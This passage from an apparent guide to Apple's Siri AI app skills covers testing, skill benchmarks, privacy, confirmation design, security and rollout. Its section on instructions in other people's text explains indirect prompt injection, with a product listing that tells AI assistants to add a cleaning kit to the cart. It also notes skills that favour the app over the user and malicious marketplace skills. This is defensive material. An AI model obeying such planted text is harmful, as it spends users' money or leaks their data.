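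The app might also have too many similar tools. If it offers both "edit drill", which replaces all the drill's details, and "add to notes", the model may pick "edit drill" when a coach only wants to add a comment. The developer could take the marker off "edit drill" if coaches rarely need it by voice. Otherwise, the developer should state in its description that it isn't for adding comments.

After each change, the developer should rerun the other requests, because a broader description can make Siri AI open the skill when it isn't needed. For example, "Open the press break" shouldn't need the skill. The tests should also include a request like "Everyone should pass sooner on the press break, so put that in the drill for good," which should change the library version. Otherwise, they wouldn't catch a skill that always chooses tonight's practice.

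Collecting requests from real coaches also helps, because they won't all use the developer's vocabulary. Apple's *Create robust evaluations for agentic apps* (2026), another session on the Evaluations framework, covers generating additional test data and checking its quality. The developer should set some requests aside while rewriting the skill and use them only at the end, because the new wording may otherwise work for the requests used during rewriting but few others.

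The engineers didn't recommend a schedule for repeating the tests. Siri AI processes tool requests on Apple's servers, so Apple could presumably change the model there without an update to the app. It would be sensible to rerun the tests with each new beta and before each release of the app.

### Help in Xcode 27.3

The Siri Integration Advisor in Xcode gives developers feedback on how they connected an app to Siri AI, according to AI Strides. A developer could also use the coding-agent skills that Voorhees describes to have an agent find the coaching app's existing intents, mark the useful ones as tools and write the first tests.

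Neither helper replaces Siri Evaluations. An advisor can examine the code, but the developer needs to run requests to find out what Siri AI does with it. Automatic checks on the skill file can't show this either. The Agent Skills format's official checker, skills-ref, looks for syntax mistakes in the front matter, so it can miss a poor description with correct syntax, such as "Helps with rosters".

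Developers may also want a coding agent to write the app skill. An agent can produce a tidy file in seconds, but it may lack context, such as why a coach keeps two versions of a drill. Research on other agents is another reason to review such files carefully.

### Do skills help other AI agents?

Well-written skills have helped other agents considerably in controlled tests, although many tasks still failed. These studies didn't test Siri AI.

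*SkillsBench* (2026) compares agents' results on the same 87 tasks with and without skills. It covers 18 combinations of a language model and a harness, the software that lets the model use tools. People had selected the skills for quality, and programs checked the results.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average success without skills | 33.9% |
| Average success with curated skills | 50.5% |
| Average gain | 16.6 percentage points |
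| Smallest gain for any combination | 4.1 points |
| Largest gain for any combination | 25.7 points |

The average gain closed about a quarter of the gap between the original score and a perfect one. Every combination improved, but the gains varied so much that a result for one agent is a poor predictor of the result for another.

Skills that models wrote for themselves did much worse. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026), a study of 138,133 public skill files, cites a SkillsBench finding that they provided no measurable benefit. This may be because a model writing its own instructions adds little that it didn't already know. The finding doesn't cover drafts that an experienced coach has corrected, which could be much more useful.

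The length of a skill mattered too. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on agent skills, gives figures that seem to come from an earlier version of SkillsBench. Moderately long, focused skills raised success by 18.8 points, while skills with exhaustive documentation lowered it by 2.9, so a long skill can be slightly worse than none. Morgan's short draft is unlikely to have this problem, but a skill that included the coaching app's whole manual might.

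Skills can also partly make up for a weaker model. In the same figures, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, completed 27.7% of the tasks with skills, compared with 22.0% for the larger Claude Opus 4.5 without them. Anthropic has since released stronger models, which may depend less on skills for the same tasks but would still lack information about a particular app's private rules.

The results might not carry over to Siri AI. Skills in the benchmark could include code templates and reference material. Viticci writes that Apple fully supports the Agent Skills format, which allows such extras, but it isn't clear how far Siri AI can use them. Siri AI also acts through a limited set of tools that each app's developer has designed. This could make skills less important, because good tools need less explanation, or more important, because the model has seen few examples of those tools.

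### Results from the 27.3 betas

The developer reactions Tsai had collected by 11 November include no success rates for Siri AI's use of skills, and neither Gubarenko nor Voorhees reports any from Apple's engineers. On 4 November, the day after the preview opened, AI Strides found no independent measurements in the reports it used and described the success rate of multi-step requests as unverified.

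A developer can get a more useful answer for one app by copying SkillsBench's method. The coaching app's developer could run the same 50 requests with and without `practice-notes`, keeping the tools and stored drills the same. Repeating each request four times would give 200 results for each version. If the skill made no difference, the developer could remove it and have one fewer file to maintain.

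The comparison could also include a second version of the skill, which for the coaching app might be half as long. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) compares alternative published skills on the same task and traces which instructions the agents use, skip or supplement. If Siri AI never searches the notes even though the skill recommends it, the developer could make that instruction clearer or check whether the search tool's description discourages its use. If Siri AI gets the same results without the instruction, the developer can delete it.

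## What data leaves the device, and what could go wrong?

When Siri AI uses an app's tool, it sends the request to Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers. The app then receives the values it needs to carry out the action. Apple designed the servers so that its staff can't read the requests. That design doesn't control what the app does with the data it receives or stop Siri AI from choosing the wrong action.

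### What goes to Apple's servers

Gubarenko reports that the engineers at the 5 November lab said that when Siri calls a custom tool, the request that leaves the device includes information about the tools and their parameters. For the note about Maya, that would mean at least the tool's name and description, the drill and the text of the note.

The results of tool calls probably go to the servers too, because the model needs each result to choose its next step. If a coach asks for a practice based on what went wrong on Saturday, the model has to read Saturday's notes, which may include remarks about children on the team. A developer can limit the data sent by having the search tool return only what the task needs, leaving out details such as the players' birth dates and their parents' phone numbers.

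In June, MacRumors (2026) quoted an interview in which Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, said that a person's data "stays on your phone" and that Apple doesn't learn it. The first claim is too simple for tools, because their requests leave the phone. The second depends on how well Private Cloud Compute works.

Tools don't work offline in this preview, so a coach in a gym with no signal would have to type the note about Maya. Siri can still do some other tasks on the device without a connection. The engineers were answering only about the preview, so Apple could add offline support later, but the engineers didn't promise it.

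### How Private Cloud Compute protects a request

Apple published the original design in June 2024, when it introduced the service. It works roughly like this:

1. The device encrypts the request so that only certain servers can open it. A relay run by another company hides the device's internet address.
2. A server decrypts the request, runs the model and returns the answer. It then deletes the data.
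3. The server software has no general way for Apple's administrators to log in and look at requests.
4. Apple lists every version of the software in a public log. The device refuses to send a request to a server unless the server can prove that it runs a listed version.

The server has to decrypt the request, because a language model can't normally work on encrypted text. Privacy therefore depends on the software that handles the decrypted text. Outside researchers can download the listed versions of this software and look for ways that data could escape. But they can't physically inspect the machine that handled a particular request, so they still have to trust the hardware that produces the proof.

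Apple has since extended the service to Nvidia processors in Google's cloud, with the same privacy guarantees, according to Sebastian Marineau-Mes, who runs Apple's team for these features. Tom's Guide, which quotes him, adds that the system doesn't store personal data or make it accessible to Apple or anyone else. The 2024 design was for servers with Apple's chips, so it doesn't explain how outsiders can check the servers at Google. It is also unclear whether the servers at Apple or those at Google handle a given tool request.

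### What the app learns

The app has to know what the user wants done. In the imaginary shoe order, the data would go to several places:

| Recipient | What it receives |
|---|---|
| Private Cloud Compute | The request, information about the tools, the parameters and probably the results |
| The shopping app | The shoes, the size, the delivery day and the choice of card |
| The shop's own servers | The order and the delivery address |
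| Apple's staff | Nothing they can read, according to Apple |

Once the shop has the order, it can store and use the details as its own privacy policy and the law allow, just as if the customer had placed the order by tapping buttons.

An app's code receives only the values of the tool's parameters, so it doesn't automatically get the whole conversation. But the developer decides what the parameters are. Suppose the ordering tool has an optional parameter called "Reason for purchase", and the customer mentioned earlier that the shoes were for walking after knee surgery. The model might fill that in, and the shop would learn about the surgery without asking the customer. The shop doesn't need to know why a customer wants shoes, so the developer should leave the parameter out.

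### Mistaken actions and confirmation

Siri AI can misunderstand a request even when nobody is trying to mislead it. How much that matters depends on the action:

| Action | Result of a mistake | Reasonable protection |
|---|---|---|
| Find a play | The coach sees the wrong play | None |
| Add a note | A drill has an unwanted sentence | Say which drill has the new note |
| Archive 40 players | The coach has to restore them | Show the number and ask first |
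| Email notes about a child | The wrong person reads them | Show the recipient and the text, and ask first |
| Order shoes | The customer pays for the wrong pair | Show the shoes and the total, and ask first |
| Delete a team permanently | The coach loses its records | Don't offer the action as a tool |

The developer has to build most of these protections, using the confirmation step in App Intents. An action can also prompt the person for information to prevent a later mistake. In a June session, Apple showed a timer app that prompts for a name if another timer is already running, so that the person can tell the timers apart.

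Siri used to ask for confirmation itself before sending messages or making payments, according to CodersHigh, an unofficial copy of Apple's older design guidelines. Apple had defined those tasks, so Siri could recognize a payment in any app that supported them. Apple's schemas likewise let Siri AI recognize what an action does. For a custom tool called "Place order", Siri AI has only the developer's description, and it isn't clear whether it would ask for confirmation itself. Until Apple's guidance or a test shows that it does, it is safer for developers to assume that the app has to ask.

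A good confirmation shows details from the app rather than the model's summary of them. If Siri AI puts size 8 shoes in the cart for a customer who wears a size 9, the customer could catch the mistake by reading "Harrier 3, size 8, $107", but not by reading "Shall I order the shoes you wanted?"

People stop reading confirmations if they see too many. Suppose Siri AI gets 20 of every 1,000 orders wrong. If customers notice nine in ten of the mistakes, two wrong orders get through, but if they are used to tapping "yes" and notice only half, ten get through. An app that asks for confirmation before opening a team or finding a play makes people less likely to read its more important questions.

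### Instructions in other people's text

A language model receives the user's request, the skill's instructions and the results of tool calls as text. It can usually, but not always, tell them apart. If an email or a product listing contains a sentence that looks like an instruction, the model may follow it. This is called prompt injection, or indirect prompt injection when the text comes from someone other than the user.

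Suppose the customer asks Siri AI to compare two pairs of running shoes. One seller has written in the product description that AI assistants should also put a $30 cleaning kit in the cart. A person would ignore the line or find it odd, but Siri AI might add the kit. The customer might notice only if the confirmation listed each item.

The damage could be greater when a request involves several apps. An assistant that can read private notes, read messages from strangers and send email could leak the notes if one of those messages misleads it, even if each app works as its developer intended. In Apple's example of the favorite sneakers, content from one app also goes to a person through another, although that content is harmless.

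Private Cloud Compute doesn't prevent this. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the request on its way to the server, but the seller's sentence is already in the text the model has to read.

Some features of the system do limit the harm:

- Siri AI can call only tools that developers have marked, so an instruction to delete a team fails if no tool can do it.
- The rules on when an app's tools are visible keep most of the device's tools out of reach during any one request. It isn't clear whether an app's name counts as context when it appears in a message and not in the user's own words.
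- A confirmation in the app's code appears whatever led the model to call the tool.

The last is the most reliable because it doesn't depend on the model detecting the trick. A skill could also include a rule to treat product descriptions only as information. That may help when Siri AI opens the skill, but the rule is only more text in the model's input, and the model may not follow it.

In June, there was little evidence about how well Siri AI resists such attacks. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* noted that no independent researchers had tested the new Siri in real use. At that point, Siri could use only actions that Apple had defined. Custom tools give it many more actions and many more kinds of text to read, so tests of the June version would cover only part of the risk now.

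### Skills that favor the app over the user

A skill's developer may have different interests from its user. A restaurant app could earn a commission from some restaurants and include the instruction "For celebrations, suggest our partner restaurants first." Someone planning an anniversary dinner would hear the suggestions from Siri and might take them for neutral advice.

Apps already promote things on their own screens, where people expect it and can scroll past. Because a skill works out of sight, a customer who hears three suggestions doesn't know that the app had thirty suitable tables, or why Siri AI chose those three. According to Tom's Guide, Siri AI won't have the conversation-based ads that other chatbot companies are exploring, but a skill like this one could have a similar effect without Apple selling any advertising.

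A developer could also write a self-serving tool description, such as one that calls the tool the best choice for any purchase, hoping that Siri AI would pick it over another app's tool. The visibility rules make this less useful, since a description can influence the choice only when its tool is available.

Apple's main check is App Review, which examines apps before they go on the App Store. Skills are fairly easy to review because they are short, written in ordinary language and included in the app. A reviewer would immediately understand the instruction about partner restaurants. A subtler instruction, such as "Suggest restaurants with instant confirmation first", would be harder to judge, because it sounds helpful but would have the same effect if only the partners offered instant confirmation. App Review has no public record with skills yet, since developers can't release them until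 spring 2027.

A skill might also influence what Siri AI does with other apps. An iPhone app can't normally read another app's data, but Siri AI can carry content between apps. If a skill could get Siri AI to collect information from other apps and pass it to a tool in the skill's own app, that app would gain access to their data. Running each skill as a separate task with only its own app's tools would reduce the risk. The names Viticci found in the beta are compatible with such a design but don't confirm it.

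### Security studies of published skills

Researchers have found many security problems in skills for other AI agents. People download most of these skills from public marketplaces. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) examined 31,132 skills from two marketplaces, using automatic code checks and a language model.

| Finding | Share of skills |
|---|---|
| At least one vulnerability | 26.1% |
| A risk of sending data to outsiders | 13.3% |
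| A risk of gaining more access than intended | 11.8% |

A vulnerability can come from carelessness, so these figures don't mean that a quarter of the skills were malicious. In a check against 200 skills labelled by hand, 86.7% of the method's positive results were correct, and it found 82.5% of the real problems. The two kinds of error nearly cancel out, so if the same rates hold for the whole collection, the true share of vulnerable skills is about 27%.

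The odds of a vulnerability were 2.12 times as high for skills that included scripts as for skills that contained only instructions. Odds differ from probability, so if 20% of instruction-only skills were vulnerable, for example, about 35% of skills with scripts would be, not 42%.

*Technical Report* (2026) describes a scan for deliberate attacks in an old copy of ClawHub, a large skill marketplace. The researchers confirmed 76 highly malicious skills by hand. Some installed malware and others stole data. The real number was probably higher, because the researchers didn't have time to check everything their detectors had flagged. However, the 76 may include some near-duplicates, because they counted copies published under another name separately.

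*SkillProbe* (2026) cites a follow-up study that tested the behavior of 98,380 skills and found two main types of attacker, those who steal data and those who take control of the agent. The harm can spread quickly because many people may download the same skill. *SKILLLITE* (2026) compares this to software supply chain attacks, in which one compromised component affects every program that uses it.

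*Context Matters* (2026) gives a reason to be careful with the rates at which scanners flag skills, since a high rate can mean either that many skills are malicious or that the scanner raises many false alarms. A backup skill has to read files and send them somewhere, which a scanner can flag as theft if it doesn't take the skill's purpose into account. The study therefore also examines the rest of the project that a skill comes from.

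### Do the findings apply to app skills?

The percentages probably don't carry over to Siri AI, because its skills work under tighter limits:

| | Marketplace skills for coding agents | App skills for Siri AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who publishes them | Almost anyone | A developer, as part of an app |
| Checks | Often automatic; ClawHub scans after publication | App Review before release |
| Scripts | Allowed | Apparently not supported |
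| What the agent can do | Often run commands and change files | Call the tools that developers have marked |

Without scripts, a skill can't install malware by itself. A dishonest developer also has little need for a skill to misuse data the app already holds, since the app's own code can do that. The main new danger is that a skill could influence Siri AI, which has access to things the app doesn't.

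Some instruction-only skills in the marketplace study had problems, so removing scripts doesn't remove every risk. A phone may also hold more private material, such as messages, photos and saved cards, than a programmer's project folder.

Problems in marketplace skills could also reach Siri AI through honest developers. Someone building a restaurant app might copy a public booking skill, change a few words, and miss a harmful instruction on its third page. That instruction would then be in an app that customers trust. Developers should read every line of a skill they copy, which is easier if the skill is short.

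*Agent Skills in the Wild* recommends three protections: a list of permissions for each skill, a security scan before publication, and a restricted environment for running skills. Apple has something close to the last two in App Review and the limits iOS places on every app. Marking tools resembles a list of permissions, but the developer, not the user, grants the permissions.

### Ternus's caution about agents

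John Ternus, Apple's chief executive, said Apple wants Siri AI to have agentic tools, but only once Apple is sure that users understand the risks. AppleInsider's *Siri AI will not get real chatbots until Apple can secure them* (2026) reported this on 3 November, the day Apple opened the preview. "Agentic" usually describes AI that can pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision.

His other public remarks that week were similarly measured. He told *Wired* that Apple didn't want to "ship AI for AI’s sake" (Blake, 2026, *Apple’s New CEO Isn’t Worried About Siri Falling Behind on AI*). On a call with analysts on 2 November, he suggested that Siri would expand gradually.

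Ternus is reportedly less patient in private. Prior (2026), in the *Foreign Policy Journal*, relays a Bloomberg report that Apple is aiming for agentic features as early as next year, and writes that Ternus has pressed Federighi to move faster. *Apple CEO reportedly wants an agentic Siri, and he wants it fast* (Chawake, 2026) gives the same timing. Apple has commercial reasons to hurry. Gene Munster, an analyst Prior quotes, called personalized agents "the biggest risk to the Apple ecosystem" and estimated that about 20 million people already use them.

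The two accounts of Ternus don't necessarily conflict, since a company can work quickly on a feature and still delay its release. But app skills already have some features of an agent. Siri AI can choose its own steps, make up to 32 tool calls in a skill and move information between apps. The main difference from a fuller agent is that Siri AI acts on a particular request, using tools that developers choose to offer.

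Limiting the first release to developers fits Ternus's caution, because developers can find mistakes before the public depends on the system. It does less to meet his condition that users understand the risks. Customers can understand that Siri AI might order the wrong shoes, and they can check the total before paying. But they can't judge a skill without seeing it, and they have no easy way to know whether an app will ask before it spends money. To help users understand these risks by spring, Apple could show them which skill Siri AI used and require confirmation for every purchase.

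## Who can use app skills, and when?

Developers can test app skills now, but customers can't get them from the App Store until spring 2027 at the earliest. Customers will also need a supported device and language. Siri AI isn't available on iPhones or iPads in the European Union.

### Who can test skills now

For now, Apple allows only internal testing, as Levytam (2026) reported in *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers*. A developer can run a build signed for development, or send a build to internal testers through TestFlight, Apple's service for distributing test versions. A developer's team can have up to 100 internal testers, all of whom must be members of the team. External testers, who need only an invitation, can't use tools or skills yet.

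The developer of the imaginary coaching app would therefore have to add coaches to the team before they could try its skills. That also gives them some access to the developer's account with Apple, so it may be practical for three trusted coaches but not for fifty strangers. Until spring, most testers will probably know the app well, and Siri AI may find their requests easier to handle than those of ordinary customers.

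Installing the public beta of iOS 27.3 doesn't yet let people use app skills in apps from the App Store. According to MacRumors' *Third iOS 27.3 and macOS Golden Gate 27.3 Public Betas Now Available* (2026), developers can now create actions for Siri but can't yet include them in the apps that public testers download from the store.

### Two release dates

The system update and the apps that use it have separate schedules:

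| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 November 2026 | The Developer Preview opens with the first 27.3 betas |
| 16 November | The second beta adds daily usage limits |
| 30 November | Developers get the third beta |
| 7 December | Developers get the release candidate |
| Later in December (expected) | iOS 27.3 is released to everyone |
| Spring 2027 | Developers can submit apps with tools and skills |

In early November, Voorhees expected iOS 27.3 in January, based on Apple's past practice. It now looks likely to arrive sooner. A release candidate is the version Apple intends to release unless testers find a serious fault. On 7 December, Hardy (2026) wrote in *Here's when Apple will launch iOS 27.3* that the final version was days away.

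Installing the system update early doesn't make app skills available sooner. A coach who installs iOS 27.3 in December should get Siri AI's new abilities in Apple's own apps, such as Notes and Mail, but the coaching app will work with Siri as it did before.

Developers do get one improvement with iOS 27.3 itself. According to Voorhees, they will be able to customize the snippets from their apps that appear in Siri, much as Apple does for its own apps. For example, the coaching app could show a drill with its court diagram instead of a line of text.

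Apple has said "spring" but hasn't named a month. Even after submissions open, each developer has to finish an update and get it through App Review, and customers have to install it, so some apps could have skills months before others.

### Devices and languages

Siri AI needs a device that supports Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features. Among iPhones, that means the iPhone 15 Pro and later. According to Gubarenko, Apple's engineers said at the lab on 5 November that skills had no further restrictions on older supported devices.

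In the Apple forum thread *model variants with Siri AI as it relates to App Intents*, a developer pointed out that only the iPhone Air and iPhone 17 Pro were getting Apple's best on-device models, and asked whether app intents would behave differently on other phones. An Apple engineer replied that developers could try Siri on any device that supports Apple Intelligence.

The AI model on the phone should matter less for skills, because requests that use tools go through Apple's servers. It matters more for AI features that developers build into their apps with Apple's on-device models. The engineers said these models can differ between devices, and those on older devices have a context window of only 4,000 tokens.

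Apple Intelligence supports more languages than Siri AI did at first. iPhone in Canada's *Apple Details Siri AI Rollout, Beta Access and Regional Restrictions* (2026) lists German, Italian, Dutch and Danish among Apple Intelligence's languages. Siri AI gained French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish in late October, according to a report linked from MacDailyNews' *Apple’s iOS 27.3 beta adds daily usage limits for Siri AI* (2026).

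A language model can usually follow English instructions when someone speaks to it in French. A developer with customers in Quebec should still test the skill in French, because Siri AI has to match French requests to an English description.

Radar Digital's *Apple releases Siri AI for third-party apps on iOS 27.3* (2026) also mentions an age limit. This could matter for the coaching app if players use it as well as coaches.

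### The European Union

Siri AI is unavailable in the EU on iOS, iPadOS and watchOS. That list doesn't include macOS, so a developer in the EU could presumably test the Mac version of an app.

The choice of platforms suggests the reason is the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that requires the largest technology platforms to give competitors access to many of the features their own products use. The European Commission has applied the law to iOS and iPadOS but not to macOS. The Apple Watch isn't covered separately, but it depends on an iPhone.

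Apple and the Commission had a similar dispute in 2024, when Apple held Apple Intelligence back from iPhones and iPads in the EU, arguing that the law could force it to weaken privacy and security. Margrethe Vestager, then the Commission's competition chief, replied that Apple was in effect admitting that the features would limit competition. Apple Intelligence reached those devices in spring 2025, about five months after its American release. That delay doesn't show how long this one will last, because an assistant that can act inside other apps raises harder questions about what competitors should be able to do.

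The restriction also affects developers in the EU whose customers live elsewhere. One wrote on Apple's forum, in a post titled *Supported end-to-end testing route for EU-based developers targeting Siri AI*, that App Intents Testing could check the app's code but not how Siri AI finds an action, asks follow-up questions or handles confirmations on a real iPhone. The developer asked for an approved way to test these, such as remote access to a device. An internal tester in a supported country could help, but a developer who works alone may not have one.

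Apple said the preview was for "any developer", but Rui Carmo, a blogger whom Tsai quotes, saw no hope of using Siri AI on iOS in the EU and called the announcement "vaguely insulting and highly disingenuous". Tsai put "All" in quotation marks in his post's title, perhaps for the same reason.

People in the EU can use some competing agents on their iPhones. Meta's Muse had reached the App Store there by early December, according to a headline beside Levytam's *Apple Releases iOS 27.3 and iPadOS 27.3 Release Candidates [Download]* (2026). But an ordinary iPhone app can't call other apps' tools the way Siri AI can.

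### Daily limits and charges

Apple confirmed on 9 September that Siri AI would have a daily limit and that people could pay for more, as MacRumors reported in *Apple's Fine Print* (2026). Apple's support page on usage limits says they may depend on the feature, the complexity of the request and demand on Apple's systems, but doesn't give a number.

The charges start with iOS 27.3, according to AppleInsider's *Siri AI daily usage limits and fees will launch with iOS 27.3* (2026). Each device gets a free allowance, and people can raise it with iCloud+, Apple's paid storage plan. The multiples of the free allowance and the US prices below come from IT之家's *苹果iOS 27.3测试版新增Siri AI每日限额，付费订阅iCloud+可提升2~20倍* (2026), a Chinese summary of MacRumors' reporting.

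| iCloud+ plan | Monthly price | Daily allowance | Siri AI requests to the servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or 50 GB | Not applicable | Standard | 20 |
| 200 GB | $2.99 | Up to 2 times | 40 |
| 2 TB | $9.99 | Up to 5 times | 100 |
| 6 TB | $29.99 | Up to 10 times | 200 |
| 12 TB | $59.99 | Up to 20 times | 400 |

The last column is less certain. *How Siri AI's Daily Limits Work in iOS 27.3* (Levytam, 2026) reports that a technology blogger known as Pdfu found the standard allowance of 20 in the second beta. It also gives the figure of 100 for the 2 TB plan. The other three numbers are 20 multiplied by the size of the increase. *Siri AI daily limits could plunge by up to 94%* (Chawake, 2026) reports that the free allowance was previously 320. Apple hasn't confirmed these numbers and could change them before or after the release.

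The allowance resets at about midnight, and unused requests don't carry over. Family members who share an iCloud+ plan also share its extra requests, first come, first served. Simple requests, such as setting a timer or sending a text message, don't count toward the allowance.

The system is designed to count requests without connecting them to a person. IT之家's *iOS 27.3前瞻苹果AI限额* (2026) describes Pdfu's account of how it works:

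1. The device asks an Apple service for access tokens, which are unrelated to the tokens that measure text. The service knows who the person is and how much of the allowance is left, but not what the person wants to ask.
2. The service sends a batch of tokens, usually five, and the device stores them.
3. The device spends one token each time it contacts Private Cloud Compute. The token proves that the person has some allowance left but doesn't identify them.

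### How far 20 requests would go

One question to Siri AI can use several tokens. In Pdfu's example, finding an open bookshop nearby took two, and a complex task may take two or three. At three tokens each, the standard allowance would cover six complex tasks a day.

A skill might use more tokens. The shoe order described earlier needs nine responses from the model: one to open the skill, five to call the app's tools, two to ask the customer questions and one to report the result. If each response took a separate token, the customer could order two pairs of shoes a day and have two tokens left. A skill that made all 32 permitted tool calls would exceed the standard allowance by itself.

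Actual token use may be much lower, because the servers could handle several steps in one request. Developers can't plan around the exact number yet, but they have another reason to combine steps and support batches. Suppose a coach wants to add a note for each of 12 players after practice. At two tokens per note, 12 separate requests would use 24 tokens, four more than the standard allowance. If the app had a tool that accepted a list, one request with all the notes could use far fewer.

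It isn't clear whether a single custom action, such as adding a player, counts toward the limit. It has only one step, like sending a text message, but it has to go through Apple's servers. It is also unclear what happens if a user reaches the limit partway through a skill.

### Does the developer or the user pay?

Apple's engineers couldn't answer this question on 5 November, but the second beta, released 11 days later, provided part of the answer. In that beta, allowances belong to devices and iCloud+ plans, so using an app's skill presumably counts against the customer's own allowance.

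It's unclear from the beta's allowances whether test runs in Siri Evaluations count toward them. If they do, at two tokens per run, the 400 runs suggested earlier for comparing results with and without a skill would use 800 tokens. That would take 40 days on one device with the standard allowance, and two days even on the largest iCloud+ plan.

Apps that call Apple's cloud models directly have a separate limit, which Pdfu found to be five requests a day as standard and 25 with the 2 TB plan. Developers who want to offer an assistant may therefore find it more practical to provide tools for Siri AI than to build their own assistant on Apple's cloud models.

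### What Apple may do next

Apple may eventually let people choose other agents. Bloomberg's Mark Gurman has reported that Apple is considering an App Store for AI agents, according to a headline beside Levytam's report on the release candidates.

An agent from another company would presumably choose its own steps instead of leaving that to Siri AI. Apple would have to decide whether to let the agent call the tools developers had prepared for Siri AI.
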